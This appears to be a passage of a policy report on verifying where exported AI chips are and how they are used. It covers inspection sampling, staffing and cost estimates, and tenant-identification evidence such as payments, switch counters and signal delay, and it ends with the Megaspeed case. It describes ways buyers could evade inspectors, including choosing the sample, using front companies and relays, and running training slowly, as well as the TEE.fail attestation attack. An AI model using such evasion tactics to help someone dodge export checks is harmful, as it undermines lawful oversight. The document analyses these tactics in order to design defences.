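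Theft is easier to detect if somebody has taken single chips from many servers. A loss of 5% then means that 40% of the servers are missing a chip, so examining every chip in six servers gives a 95% chance of finding a server with one missing. Since the officer can't know beforehand how the chips were removed, the safer plan is to look for 59 servers and query every chip in each.

Losses may also cluster in one room. If a site has ten equal rooms and half the chips in one room are missing, the loss is again 5% of the total. An officer who checks only one room, picked at random, has a 10% chance of choosing the right one, however many chips the sample includes. Checking six chips in each of the ten rooms gives a 98% chance of finding a missing chip, but it requires more walking, opening more doors and notifying more tenants.

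The calculation is worthless if the buyer picks the sample, because a buyer that knows where the gaps are can show the officer 59 servers, or 5,900, without revealing a gap. The buyer can also control the sample indirectly, by giving the officer an incomplete list to draw from or by saying that a room is closed for maintenance.

The officer should draw the sample from the exporter's list, generate the random numbers after arriving, and count every chip the buyer can't produce as missing until it is found. Some refusals will be reasonable, such as when a hospital doesn't let strangers near its patients' data. An employee could then carry a camera into the room on a live call, or the officer could return when the tenant agrees. The officer shouldn't replace the closed room with an open one and report the sample as complete.

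### Interviews and signs of trouble

Technicians often know more than managers about what is in a building. An officer can ask them, for example, how many racks arrived in March, who unpacked the racks and which ones have left since. It is probably best to talk to technicians briefly both before the inspection, to learn where to look, and afterwards, to raise specific discrepancies.

The employer may want a manager or lawyer present when the officer interviews an employee. This protects the company from a careless answer, and in some countries it protects the employee from breaking a law on helping foreign officials. It also discourages candor. The officer can't force anyone to talk, but can ask two people the same simple question separately and compare their answers.

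Most signs of trouble have an innocent explanation too:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many chips are idle or still in boxes | The power connection is late, or customers have not arrived | The installation schedule and a letter from the utility, then a second visit |
| Serial numbers do not match | Warranty replacements or typing errors | The manufacturer's repair records |
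| Servers have just arrived from another site | The operator is closing the old site | BIS's approval of the move, and a visit to the other site on the same day |
| The site uses too little power for its declared chips | Customers are using the chips lightly | Meter readings during a test at full load |

Idle chips usually get too little attention. An operator paying interest on chips that cost $35,000 each wants to rent them out quickly. If 600 of them have been in boxes for five months, the buyer may be waiting for a chance to resell them, and boxed chips are also the easiest to move.

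### Rating the buyer and following up

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. Suppose the officer found 55 of the 59 servers in the sample, and the buyer says the other four are away for repair. The buyer's word isn't enough to justify a favorable rating, but four missing servers are weak evidence for an unfavorable one. "Unverified" fits best until the repair records arrive, though it can put an honest company on a public list. BIS could give the buyer ten days to produce the records before settling the rating.

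The supervisor who makes the final decision should see the officer's evidence. In the checks related to Russia and Belarus, specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails and shipping documents, so supervisors had to rely on the trip summary. In one case, a company had not answered the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, its supposed location. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which BIS supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

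The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found poor follow-up in China as well. BIS guidance gives specialists ten days after receiving a favorable result to submit it for closure, and five days for any other result. Of 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open months or years later. For 23 of these, nobody had carried out the check. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

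BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. The case management system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each check to see whether it is late. BIS has agreed to monitor the checks more closely.

The delays matter because a bad result should affect the buyer's next license application. In 13 of the late cases, specialists had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on BIS's internal watch list, which flags applications for extra scrutiny. In the audit on Russia and Belarus, the slowest addition to that list took 706 days, long enough that a cloud company could buy a new generation of chips.

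### BIS's officers and their workload

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks. Export control officers did about 1,620 of the checks (about 88%). The year before, they did more than 1,400 in 60 countries, according to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki.

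BIS had only 12 officers abroad for this work in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The average is about 135 checks per officer per year, or more than two a week, on top of their other duties.

The annual report's summary of these checks gives no ratings. In the earlier checks related to Russia and Belarus, BIS rated 5.6% unfavorable and 13.9% unverified. These rates are a poor guide to results at AI data centers because BIS picked those checks on suspicion of transshipment to Russia, and most of the goods were not AI chips.

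The 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong amount to about one for every 14,600 of the 9.3 million exports there. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, since most of those exports were of little concern. BIS would do better to report the share of licensed AI chips its officers have seen, because that would matter to a buyer deciding whether to cheat.

The officers' territories don't fit the newest chip rules well. Of the five countries that have needed a license since November 2026, BIS lists an officer only for Singapore and Malaysia. *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) describes a bill whose general complaint is that dozens of countries have no assigned officer. Kamlager-Dove offered the bill's proposal as an amendment in June 2026 (*Export Controls Enforcement Act*, 2026).

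BIS has been expanding. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Some of the 25 posts may have been empty, because only weeks earlier BIS had advertised for officers in Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul (International Trade Administration, *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job*, 2026). Riyadh makes sense given the chip sales to Saudi Arabia, but none of the openings was in Southeast Asia or Brazil.

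Funding for BIS's enforcement arm has also grown, from $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to $122 million in 2026, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). For 2027, Kessler requested $301 million and an increase from 299 to 669 positions. BIS as a whole asked for $450 million, including funding for 38 engineers who would assess technology for licensing and court cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

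It is hard to say whether 65 officers would be enough, partly because BIS has not worked out how many it needs. GAO found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs one year at a time, as part of its budget request.

### Officers for 300 sites

If BIS visited 300 data centers twice a year, it would make 600 visits. At the 2025 pace of 135 checks per officer, five officers could handle them.

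But those checks were probably much smaller jobs. The 23 verifications in China and Hong Kong that BIS never carried out involved goods worth an average of $76,000, about the price of two AI chips including their share of the server's price. An officer can confirm the location of one machine tool in an afternoon, but finding 59 servers in a data center takes about ten hours at ten minutes each, not counting the time needed to compare inventories or interview staff.

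A more realistic plan might send two officers for three days. Each would also need two days for travel and five for preparation and writing up, so a visit would take 20 officer-days. If liaison work, training and leave keep an officer busy for the rest of the year, perhaps 150 days remain for visits:

600 visits × 20 officer-days ÷ 150 days per officer = 80 officers.

That is more than three times the 25 posts BIS had in July 2026, and more than the 65 it wants for all kinds of goods worldwide. If one officer could handle a visit alone in five days, including travel, 20 officers would be enough. The estimate depends far more on how thorough the visits are than on the number of sites. Filing serial numbers in advance and running a remote query before the trip could cut several days from each visit.

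The cost of inspections is easier to defend. BIS's 2027 request included $151.9 million for 290 new agents at home and about 40 officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*. That averages about $460,000 per post. Officers abroad probably cost more because the government also houses them, but at that average, 80 officers would cost about $37 million a year. If each of the 300 sites held as many chips as the one in Johor, the hardware would be worth about $15 billion, and the annual cost of inspections would be roughly a quarter of 1% of that. BIS could reasonably charge buyers a fee to cover it.

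### Who should inspect

Inspectors could also come from outside government. Nvidia already does its own post-shipment verifications at customers' sites, and BIS could also accept reports from independent auditors.

| Inspector | Access | Skill | Cost | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government officers | Need the host government's consent | Strong on evidence and interviews, often weak on hardware | About $61,000 per visit in the example above, paid by taxpayers unless BIS charges a fee | Some, if they also promote trade |
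| Chip maker's staff | Can enter under a sales or support contract | Best on hardware | Low where engineers already visit | Severe, because the buyer is their customer |
| Independent auditors | Can enter under a contract | Good on records, variable on hardware | About $40,000 for 20 days' work at $2,000 a day | Serious if the buyer chooses and pays them |

Officers have an advantage because buyers fear them, since an officer's report can end a buyer's supply of chips. Officers can also combine what they see with intelligence that no company has. However, BIS's job advertisement required training as a criminal investigator and proficiency with firearms, but no knowledge of computer hardware, so an officer visiting a data center should bring an engineer.

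Officers are not perfectly neutral. The advertised posts were in the embassy's commercial section, and the duties included supporting trade fairs and trade missions. The conflict of interest is worse when trade promotion staff carry out the check themselves. A GAO review of firearms exports found that BIS and the International Trade Administration had no guidance on separating trade promotion from checks, so BIS could not be confident that such staff were qualified and impartial.

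Nvidia's engineers know what a healthy server looks like and can match serial numbers with the company's sales and repair records. Some sites may also admit them but refuse a foreign official. But Nvidia makes money from the sites it would inspect, and an honest report could lose it a customer and invite questions about its own conduct. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). The Commerce Department, which licenses the exports, had approved those sales, so it might not welcome bad news about them either.

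Political pressure can push a company the other way. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia announced its stricter program the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress. Bloomberg called the program a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia may well look hard for diverted chips while Congress is watching, but BIS can't count on that effort lasting.

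Independent auditors could work in large numbers and in many countries, and buyers could pay for them. But an auditor who wants next year's contract may go easy on the client. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

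BIS could copy this arrangement. It would approve a pool of auditing firms, assign one to each site at random and pay it from the buyers' fees. Nvidia and the server makers would supply serial numbers and the query software, but would not rate anyone. BIS officers would repeat a tenth of the visits. On the assumptions above, 60 repeat visits a year would need eight officers, and the others could work on sites BIS already suspects. Each repeat visit would have to take place within a few days of the auditor's, since otherwise the two counts might differ only because chips had moved in between.

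## Finding out who uses the chips and for what

A data center can pass an inventory while serving a forbidden customer, because that customer needs only an account to use the chips. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That may be true for the user, but an inspector counting chips would find a smuggled one missing and would not detect that one had been rented.

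### One disguised tenant among 20,000 chips

Suppose the buyer of 20,000 H200s, whose order looked far too big for its contracts, has since rented out every chip. One customer, a game studio registered in Singapore, rents 2,000 of them, in 250 servers. The studio says it uses them to draw scenery, but a Chinese AI developer set up the studio and trains its own models on the chips. The 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of almost 32 million, more than two and a half times the November 2026 rule's threshold. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about two months.

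A visiting officer finds all 20,000 serial numbers. The studio's servers look and sound like the ones beside them. The officer can read the labels on the racks, watch the power meters and talk to technicians, who have probably never met the customer. But the officer can't see who is typing commands in Shenzhen. A list of running programs would show only the names the studio chose for them.

The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access", so using a front company does not legally avoid it. The officer therefore mainly needs to know who the user is. The officer also needs to know what the user is computing if the user claims the exemption for commercial recommender systems or if officials suspect military work.

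### What the operator's records can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who could falsify it | What it exposes about innocent customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer contracts | The declared customer, the number of chips and any right to resell access | The customer, alone or with the operator | Prices, plans and partners |
| Billing | Who paid, and for how many chip-hours | The operator can alter invoices, and the customer can pay through another company | Spending and the size of coming projects |
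| Access logs | Which accounts connected, when, and from which network addresses | The operator can edit them, and users can connect through a relay | Employees' names, hours and locations |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, and which chips worked together | The operator controls the equipment, and a tenant can send meaningless data | Business contacts, and the data itself if it is unencrypted |
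| Power use | How hard the chips worked, and in what rhythm | The operator can alter its own meters, and a tenant can run useless calculations | Little, unless the readings are detailed enough to identify programs |
| Records of computing jobs | The number of chips per job, and how long it ran | Whoever runs the scheduling software, often the tenant | Research plans, and sometimes code |

Payments are probably the best place to start. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the studio owes about $3.65 million a month. If its latest accounts show 30 employees and yearly sales of $6 million, the officer should ask where the money comes from. The invoice will name the studio, but the bank's record may show a transfer from Hong Kong. A more careful developer would first invest the money in the studio through a Singaporean fund. The studio's payments would then look like those of any start-up spending its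 investors' money.

The studio's users can connect through a relay server in Singapore, so the access logs show only Singaporean addresses. Working hours don't help locate the users, because Singapore and China share a time zone. A drop in use in the first week of October might suggest that they are in China, since most Chinese offices close that week and Singaporean ones don't. But the drop wouldn't prove that the studio is fake, because a real game studio may well employ programmers in Chengdu.

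Traffic leaving the building is also hard to interpret. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in nine minutes. A game studio may send that much data on an ordinary day.

Traffic between the chips is more revealing. Chips that draw separate scenes barely need to communicate, while chips that train one large model exchange results thousands of times a day. The network switches count this traffic without reading it. If all 2,000 chips exchange data in regular bursts for eight weeks, they are doing something other than drawing scenes. The studio may still be training a legitimate model to control the characters in its games, so the counts can show that the declared use is wrong but not who is using the chips.

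Large training runs affect power use too. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that thousands of chips pausing at once could change a data center's power draw by tens of megawatts. The studio's servers draw at most 2.55 of the site's 25.5 megawatts, so the officer would need readings for individual racks. In a 2020 experiment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Copos and Peisert identified scientific programs from a rack's power use. They found up to 95% of the runs they were looking for, and up to 95% of their identifications were right, but nobody was trying to disguise the programs. Even an honest operator may erase the pattern by accident, because Nvidia's newer racks store energy to protect the grid from swings in power use.

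Job records could establish how the studio uses its chips, for example by showing that one job occupied all 2,000 for 58 days. But large customers often rent bare machines and schedule the work themselves, in which case the operator knows only when the lease began.

An honest operator that compared these records would have a good chance of noticing the studio. But nearly all of them could be rewritten by a dishonest operator, so the officer should rely most on evidence held by others, such as the bank, the utility or the company that runs the outside network line.

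### Protecting the other customers

The site may have 300 customers, but the officer does not need all their names. Exceeding the threshold takes 758 of these chips, so at most 26 customers could each exceed it on their own. The operator could first provide a list that identifies customers by number and shows how many chips each one rents and which country its payments come from. The officer would then ask for the names of the largest customers and any with unusual payments. A hospital that rents 40 chips to analyze scans would stay anonymous, and the check would not involve its patients' images.

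A developer that knew about this method could open 20 accounts with 100 chips each. The switch counters would help catch this, because chips in supposedly unrelated accounts would be exchanging data. The accounts might also share a payer or a storage system. The rule counts the total computing power a site supplies to all such companies together, so the officer should also check some small accounts at random.

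BIS may have its own list of suspected front companies, which it does not want to show to a foreign operator. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let them find the names that appear on both BIS's list and the operator's customer list without revealing the rest. This would protect the operator's customers and BIS's investigations, but it would miss any front company that BIS did not already suspect.

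Some tenants encrypt their work so that even the operator can't read it. A hospital has good reason to do this, but so does a developer disguising what it does, so encryption by itself is poor evidence of wrongdoing. The operator can still see payments, power use and the volume of traffic.

The officer can reduce the exposure further by reading records at the site and taking away only those relevant to a discrepancy. The contract should also state who may see the records, since a customer may reasonably accept an export control check but object if its records reach a tax office or a competitor.

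### Telling a recommender system from a general model

Suppose a Chinese online shop openly rents 5,000 chips at the same site. It needs no license for them if they run a commercial recommender system, which chooses the products that each shopper sees. BIS says it exempts this use because such functions "do not pose the same national security threat". But the same chips can train a general AI model, so in this case the officer must find out what the customer is computing.

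An officer with readings from the chips could fairly easily have told the training of an older recommender from that of a large language model. Older recommenders consist mostly of enormous tables with a row for each shopper and product, so the chips spend much of their time looking up rows rather than calculating. The Chinese video company Kuaishou reported in 2025 that training one of its older ranking models used only 4.6% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model.

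Kuaishou then built a recommender called OneRec that works much like a language model, and its training used 23.7% of capacity. A 15% cutoff would have classified Kuaishou's old system and its replacement differently, although both recommend videos. A later version, OneRec-Think, combines recommendation with dialogue and written reasoning. Sensors cannot determine whether a shopping assistant that can also discuss chemistry counts as a recommender, because that is a legal question.

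A company could also disguise the training of a general model by running it slowly. At 5% of the chips' capacity instead of 40%, a two-month training run would take about 16 months. Measuring how hard the chips work is therefore still useful, because a company that cheated this way would have to wait much longer for its model and pay much more rent.

The data and the results are better evidence of what the chips are used for. A recommender learns mainly from clicks, purchases and viewing times, while a general model learns from huge collections of text, code and images. A recommender that serves shoppers is busy in the evening and quiet at four in the morning. A steady load through the night does not by itself show that the chips are training a general model, because many shops retrain their recommenders overnight on the day's clicks.

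The officer could also test the model by asking it to translate a paragraph or write a short program. An older recommender can't do either. If the model does both well, the shop will have trouble claiming the exemption. But the shop could show the officer one model while it trains another, or work on recommendations during the visit and switch to a general model afterwards.

These tests are intrusive because viewing histories can reveal a person's health, religion or sexuality. The shop could remove shoppers' identities and run the tests on its own machines. It is reasonable to ask more of the shop than of the hospital because the shop chose to claim an exemption that depends on its purpose.

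Outsiders can learn little about chip use in American data centers without such access. Rogelberg describes a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which estimated that the Chinese company ByteDance would be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of the year, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Rogelberg notes that some of these chips may not serve Chinese AI labs, because ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business. The November rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so BIS cannot use it to find out. The report estimates that these data centers provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips.

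### Research on verifying computing work

In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a declared model against the work that chips actually did. Each chip's firmware, its built-in software, would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights to the chip's memory. The developer would keep a full record of its training, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, check that each matched the record, and rerun short stretches of the training to confirm the record.

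If the disguised developer used 2,000 of the site's 20,000 chips, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That chip would give the officer a fingerprint that matched none of the declared models. But Shavit's proposal was a design with no working system or measured error rate, and it needed firmware that chips did not have.

A developer might also forge the training record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a defense in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model briefly performs unusually well on data it has just been trained on, so an inspector can check whether an intermediate version of the model shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used. In experiments, their procedures caught all the attacks known from earlier research on training records, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake may invent new ones.

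In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published DiFR, a method for checking models already in use. The operator and the inspector agree on the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The inspector gives the same question to a trusted copy of the model and compares the answers. Small rounding differences between chips can change an occasional word, so the inspector measures how far the answers diverge rather than requiring an exact match.

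DiFR could distinguish the full model's output from a compressed version's within 300 tokens (word fragments). It scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers also released code that works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, so DiFR is much more ready for use than Shavit's proposal.

DiFR can confirm that a declared model produced an answer, but it can't show what the other chips were doing. An inspector could partly fill this gap by estimating how much computing the declared answers required. If the shop has 5,000 chips running and its recommendations account for only 3,000, it needs to explain the other 2,000. The shop would also have to give the inspector a trusted copy of its recommender, which it may regard as its most valuable secret.

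Even a low error rate matters at this scale. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) tested a related method for catching an attacker who hides stolen model weights in ordinary answers, and reported a false alarm rate of 0.01% on a model with 30 billion parameters. At that rate, a million checks on honest work would produce about 100 false alarms, so an inspector should react to a pattern of failures, not a single one.

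In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe devices that an inspector could attach to existing chips. One kind would copy some of the traffic between chips to a separate, secure group of computers, which would repeat a sample of the work. Another would measure physical signals such as power use. These devices would not rely on security features inside the chip, and the secure computers could report a violation without revealing the customer's data. However, Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they cover still have to be built or stress-tested.

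Petrie and colleagues (2025) would go further and enclose each chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. They want the design to be open so that both the buyer and the inspector can examine it. The design would require new hardware and would not cover chips already installed.

The most readily available tool is attestation, in which a machine signs a report on the software it has loaded. BIS could approve the shop's recommender program in advance, and the servers could then report whether they were running it. But operators have physical access to their servers. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from server processors. The researchers could then make work on Nvidia GPUs appear protected when it was not. For now, signed reports are a good way to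 catch dishonest tenants but are less reliable for catching dishonest operators.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location is easier to verify than purpose. A server at a known place, called a landmark, can send the chip a random number to sign, as a visiting officer would, and measure the delay before the answer arrives. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal has to go both ways, so

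maximum distance in kilometers = 150 × delay in milliseconds.

In optical fiber, light travels about a third more slowly, which reduces the 150 to 100.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a response in 3 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor. The chip is at most 450 kilometers away, or 300 if the signal traveled through fiber. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber, or 17 over a perfect radio link.

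The test also catches a server in Johor that forwards the number to a chip in Shenzhen, because forwarding adds to the delay. It would not catch someone who had extracted the chip's key and installed it on a computer in Johor.

A slow answer is weak evidence of where a chip is, because a busy network can delay even a signal from the building next door. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds could have come from Johor or Shenzhen. The landmark should therefore repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result. The test is also harder to use near borders. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need an answer in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border, and the chip may need longer than that just to sign the number.

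The game studio would pass every one of these tests, since its chips are exactly where they should be.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators were expected to put it in the annual defense bill (newsletter item posted as Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott supported adding chip restrictions to that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released a text with new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House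 could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

Earlier versions of the bill did not require signal delay, which the Act's supporters often talk about. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certifications by an American-headquartered company that kept secure control of the chips. The version the committee approved in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, but the department could answer it by requiring short notice.

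Neither an audit of this kind nor a signal from the chip would expose the disguised developer. Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would separately make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access. The November rule already requires one for large data centers abroad, but a later administration could drop a rule more easily than a requirement in law.

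Chip companies have disagreed about whether tracking is feasible, at least in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia has also confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and will require some foreign cloud companies to use, can indicate which country a chip is in. This makes it hard to argue that tracking by country is infeasible, though tracking is harder when a chip's owner tampers with the machine.

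Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the feature could compromise the systems the chips power. A flaw in compulsory software would give hackers the same way into many machines. The risk depends on the design, though. Nvidia's recent chips already have signing keys, and a program that only signs a number and returns it can be short enough for outsiders to check thoroughly. Foster's next proposal would be riskier, because a fault in it could shut down a hospital's computers. Newsroom America reports that Foster wants advanced GPUs to need a license to operate, which would be verified before a chip could connect.

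The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds to privacy concerns by saying that location signals don't enable government surveillance. This is true of a signal that contains only a number and a signature, which usually confirms an address the operator has already declared. Software that also reports how heavily each chip is used reveals more. The group also argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could verify where chips were. That argument makes sense if the concern is smuggling, but location signals give BIS no more reason to trust an operator's customer list.

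Buyers may not believe any of these assurances. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. It could reassure some buyers by publishing the tracking code and letting an independent body run the landmarks.

BIS also has reason for distrust, because the buyer controls the machine and can block the signal. A chip that sends no signal may be broken, switched off or in China. A license condition should therefore specify what happens when the signal is missing. For example, the operator might have ten days to explain, after which BIS could ask to see the chip.

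### Combining records, devices and visits

| Question | Records | Devices | Visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the customer? | Payments and ownership records are the best evidence | They can link accounts, but can't name the person behind them | Interviews may raise doubts |
| Where are the chips? | Shipping papers give the declared address | Signal delay gives a maximum distance, as often as BIS wants | An officer can confirm the building and the rack |
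| Are many chips working as one? | Job records show this if the operator keeps them | Switch counters and rack meters give the best evidence | An officer sees only one day |
| What are the chips computing? | Contracts and training records give the customer's account | Repeating samples of the work could test that account, but most tools are immature | An officer can watch a test of the declared model |

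In the game studio's case, the first warning would probably come from the switch counters, which would show 2,000 chips working together when they should be rendering separate scenes. That would justify asking the bank about one customer instead of 300. A visit would then confirm that the meters and counters are connected to the studio's racks and that nobody has rewired them. If the bank's records show a link to a developer in Shenzhen, BIS has a strong case.

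If the officer's inquiries lead to an investment fund that won't name its investors, the officer knows only that a start-up is training a large model and says it is for games. After a year, when the start-up will have spent about $44 million on computing, the officer can check that claim by asking to see the game.

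## How inspections worked in recent AI chip cases

In June 2025, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Two governments, Nvidia and several news organizations have since described parts of the case, so outsiders can compare the visit's findings with other evidence. In a connected criminal case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors fake servers, but no trial has yet tested these allegations.

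### The investigation of Megaspeed

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (November 16, 2026) gives the official American timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

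Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a commentary that calls for Nvidia's chief executive to leave, cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records. The analysis found that at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), summarizing a *New York Times* investigation in a letter to the commerce secretary, described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore where the few employees rarely saw an executive. Cotton also wrote that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center.

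Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation into Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry calls the American visit of June 24 "voluntary" and says Singapore first learned from it that the United States was interested in Megaspeed. The two governments had therefore investigated the same buyer for about four months without sharing information about it.

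The police interviewed Huang on the day of the visit and impounded her passport. They wanted to know whether somebody had sent the servers elsewhere after they went through Singapore to Malaysia. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests that the BIS visit took place at Megaspeed's Singapore office. If so, the agents could question Huang and read documents but probably couldn't count many chips, because the servers had left Singapore.

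The Singaporean police decided they could not rely on the companies' declarations alone, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for records, particularly about Supermicro, an American server maker. The ministry says that Supermicro gave only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to American officials since July 2025 have produced little information. American prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026, and may have held back information to protect their case. But the United States wants countries like Singapore to help enforce its chip rules, and it will be harder to ask for that help if it doesn't answer their questions.

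In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense related to the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed, so they issued a stern warning and barred her from returning. BIS should therefore be cautious about what it learned from its own interview with her.

### Nvidia's inspections

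Nvidia was also trying to inspect Megaspeed's equipment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told senators on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off because it would not open some boxes, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026). *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) dates the cutoff to June 2025. If these accounts are right, Nvidia stopped sales when the buyer refused an inspection, as a good access condition would require.

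*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also given other accounts. In mid-November 2025, the company told Bloomberg that its checks of Megaspeed's inventory had turned up nothing out of place. It added that American officials, in answer to its question, had said it did not have to stop supplying Megaspeed. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang.

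These accounts could all be true, since Nvidia might have asked the government before June 2025 and Megaspeed might have opened the boxes later. But Nvidia has not publicly explained how a buyer that resisted inspection in June had a clean inventory by November.

Bloomberg's reporting raises doubts about the inventory. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. This could be an honest mistake, since a server maker may know the final buyer when Nvidia does not. But if Nvidia's inspectors used the same count, they could have found every chip on their list and still missed more than a third of the 136,000 in the customs records.

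Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may have been mistaken, or the hardware may have been moved before anyone asked them. Nvidia declined to comment. In December 2025, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held.

Malaysian trade records, the most awkward evidence for Nvidia, show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped sales to the company. An Nvidia spokesman said the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components since the ban. Replacements seem unlikely to account for all of these imports, which equal about one chip for every eight in the earlier customs count. A server maker or distributor might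 have delivered chips it already had, which would mean Nvidia's ban did not bind its partners.

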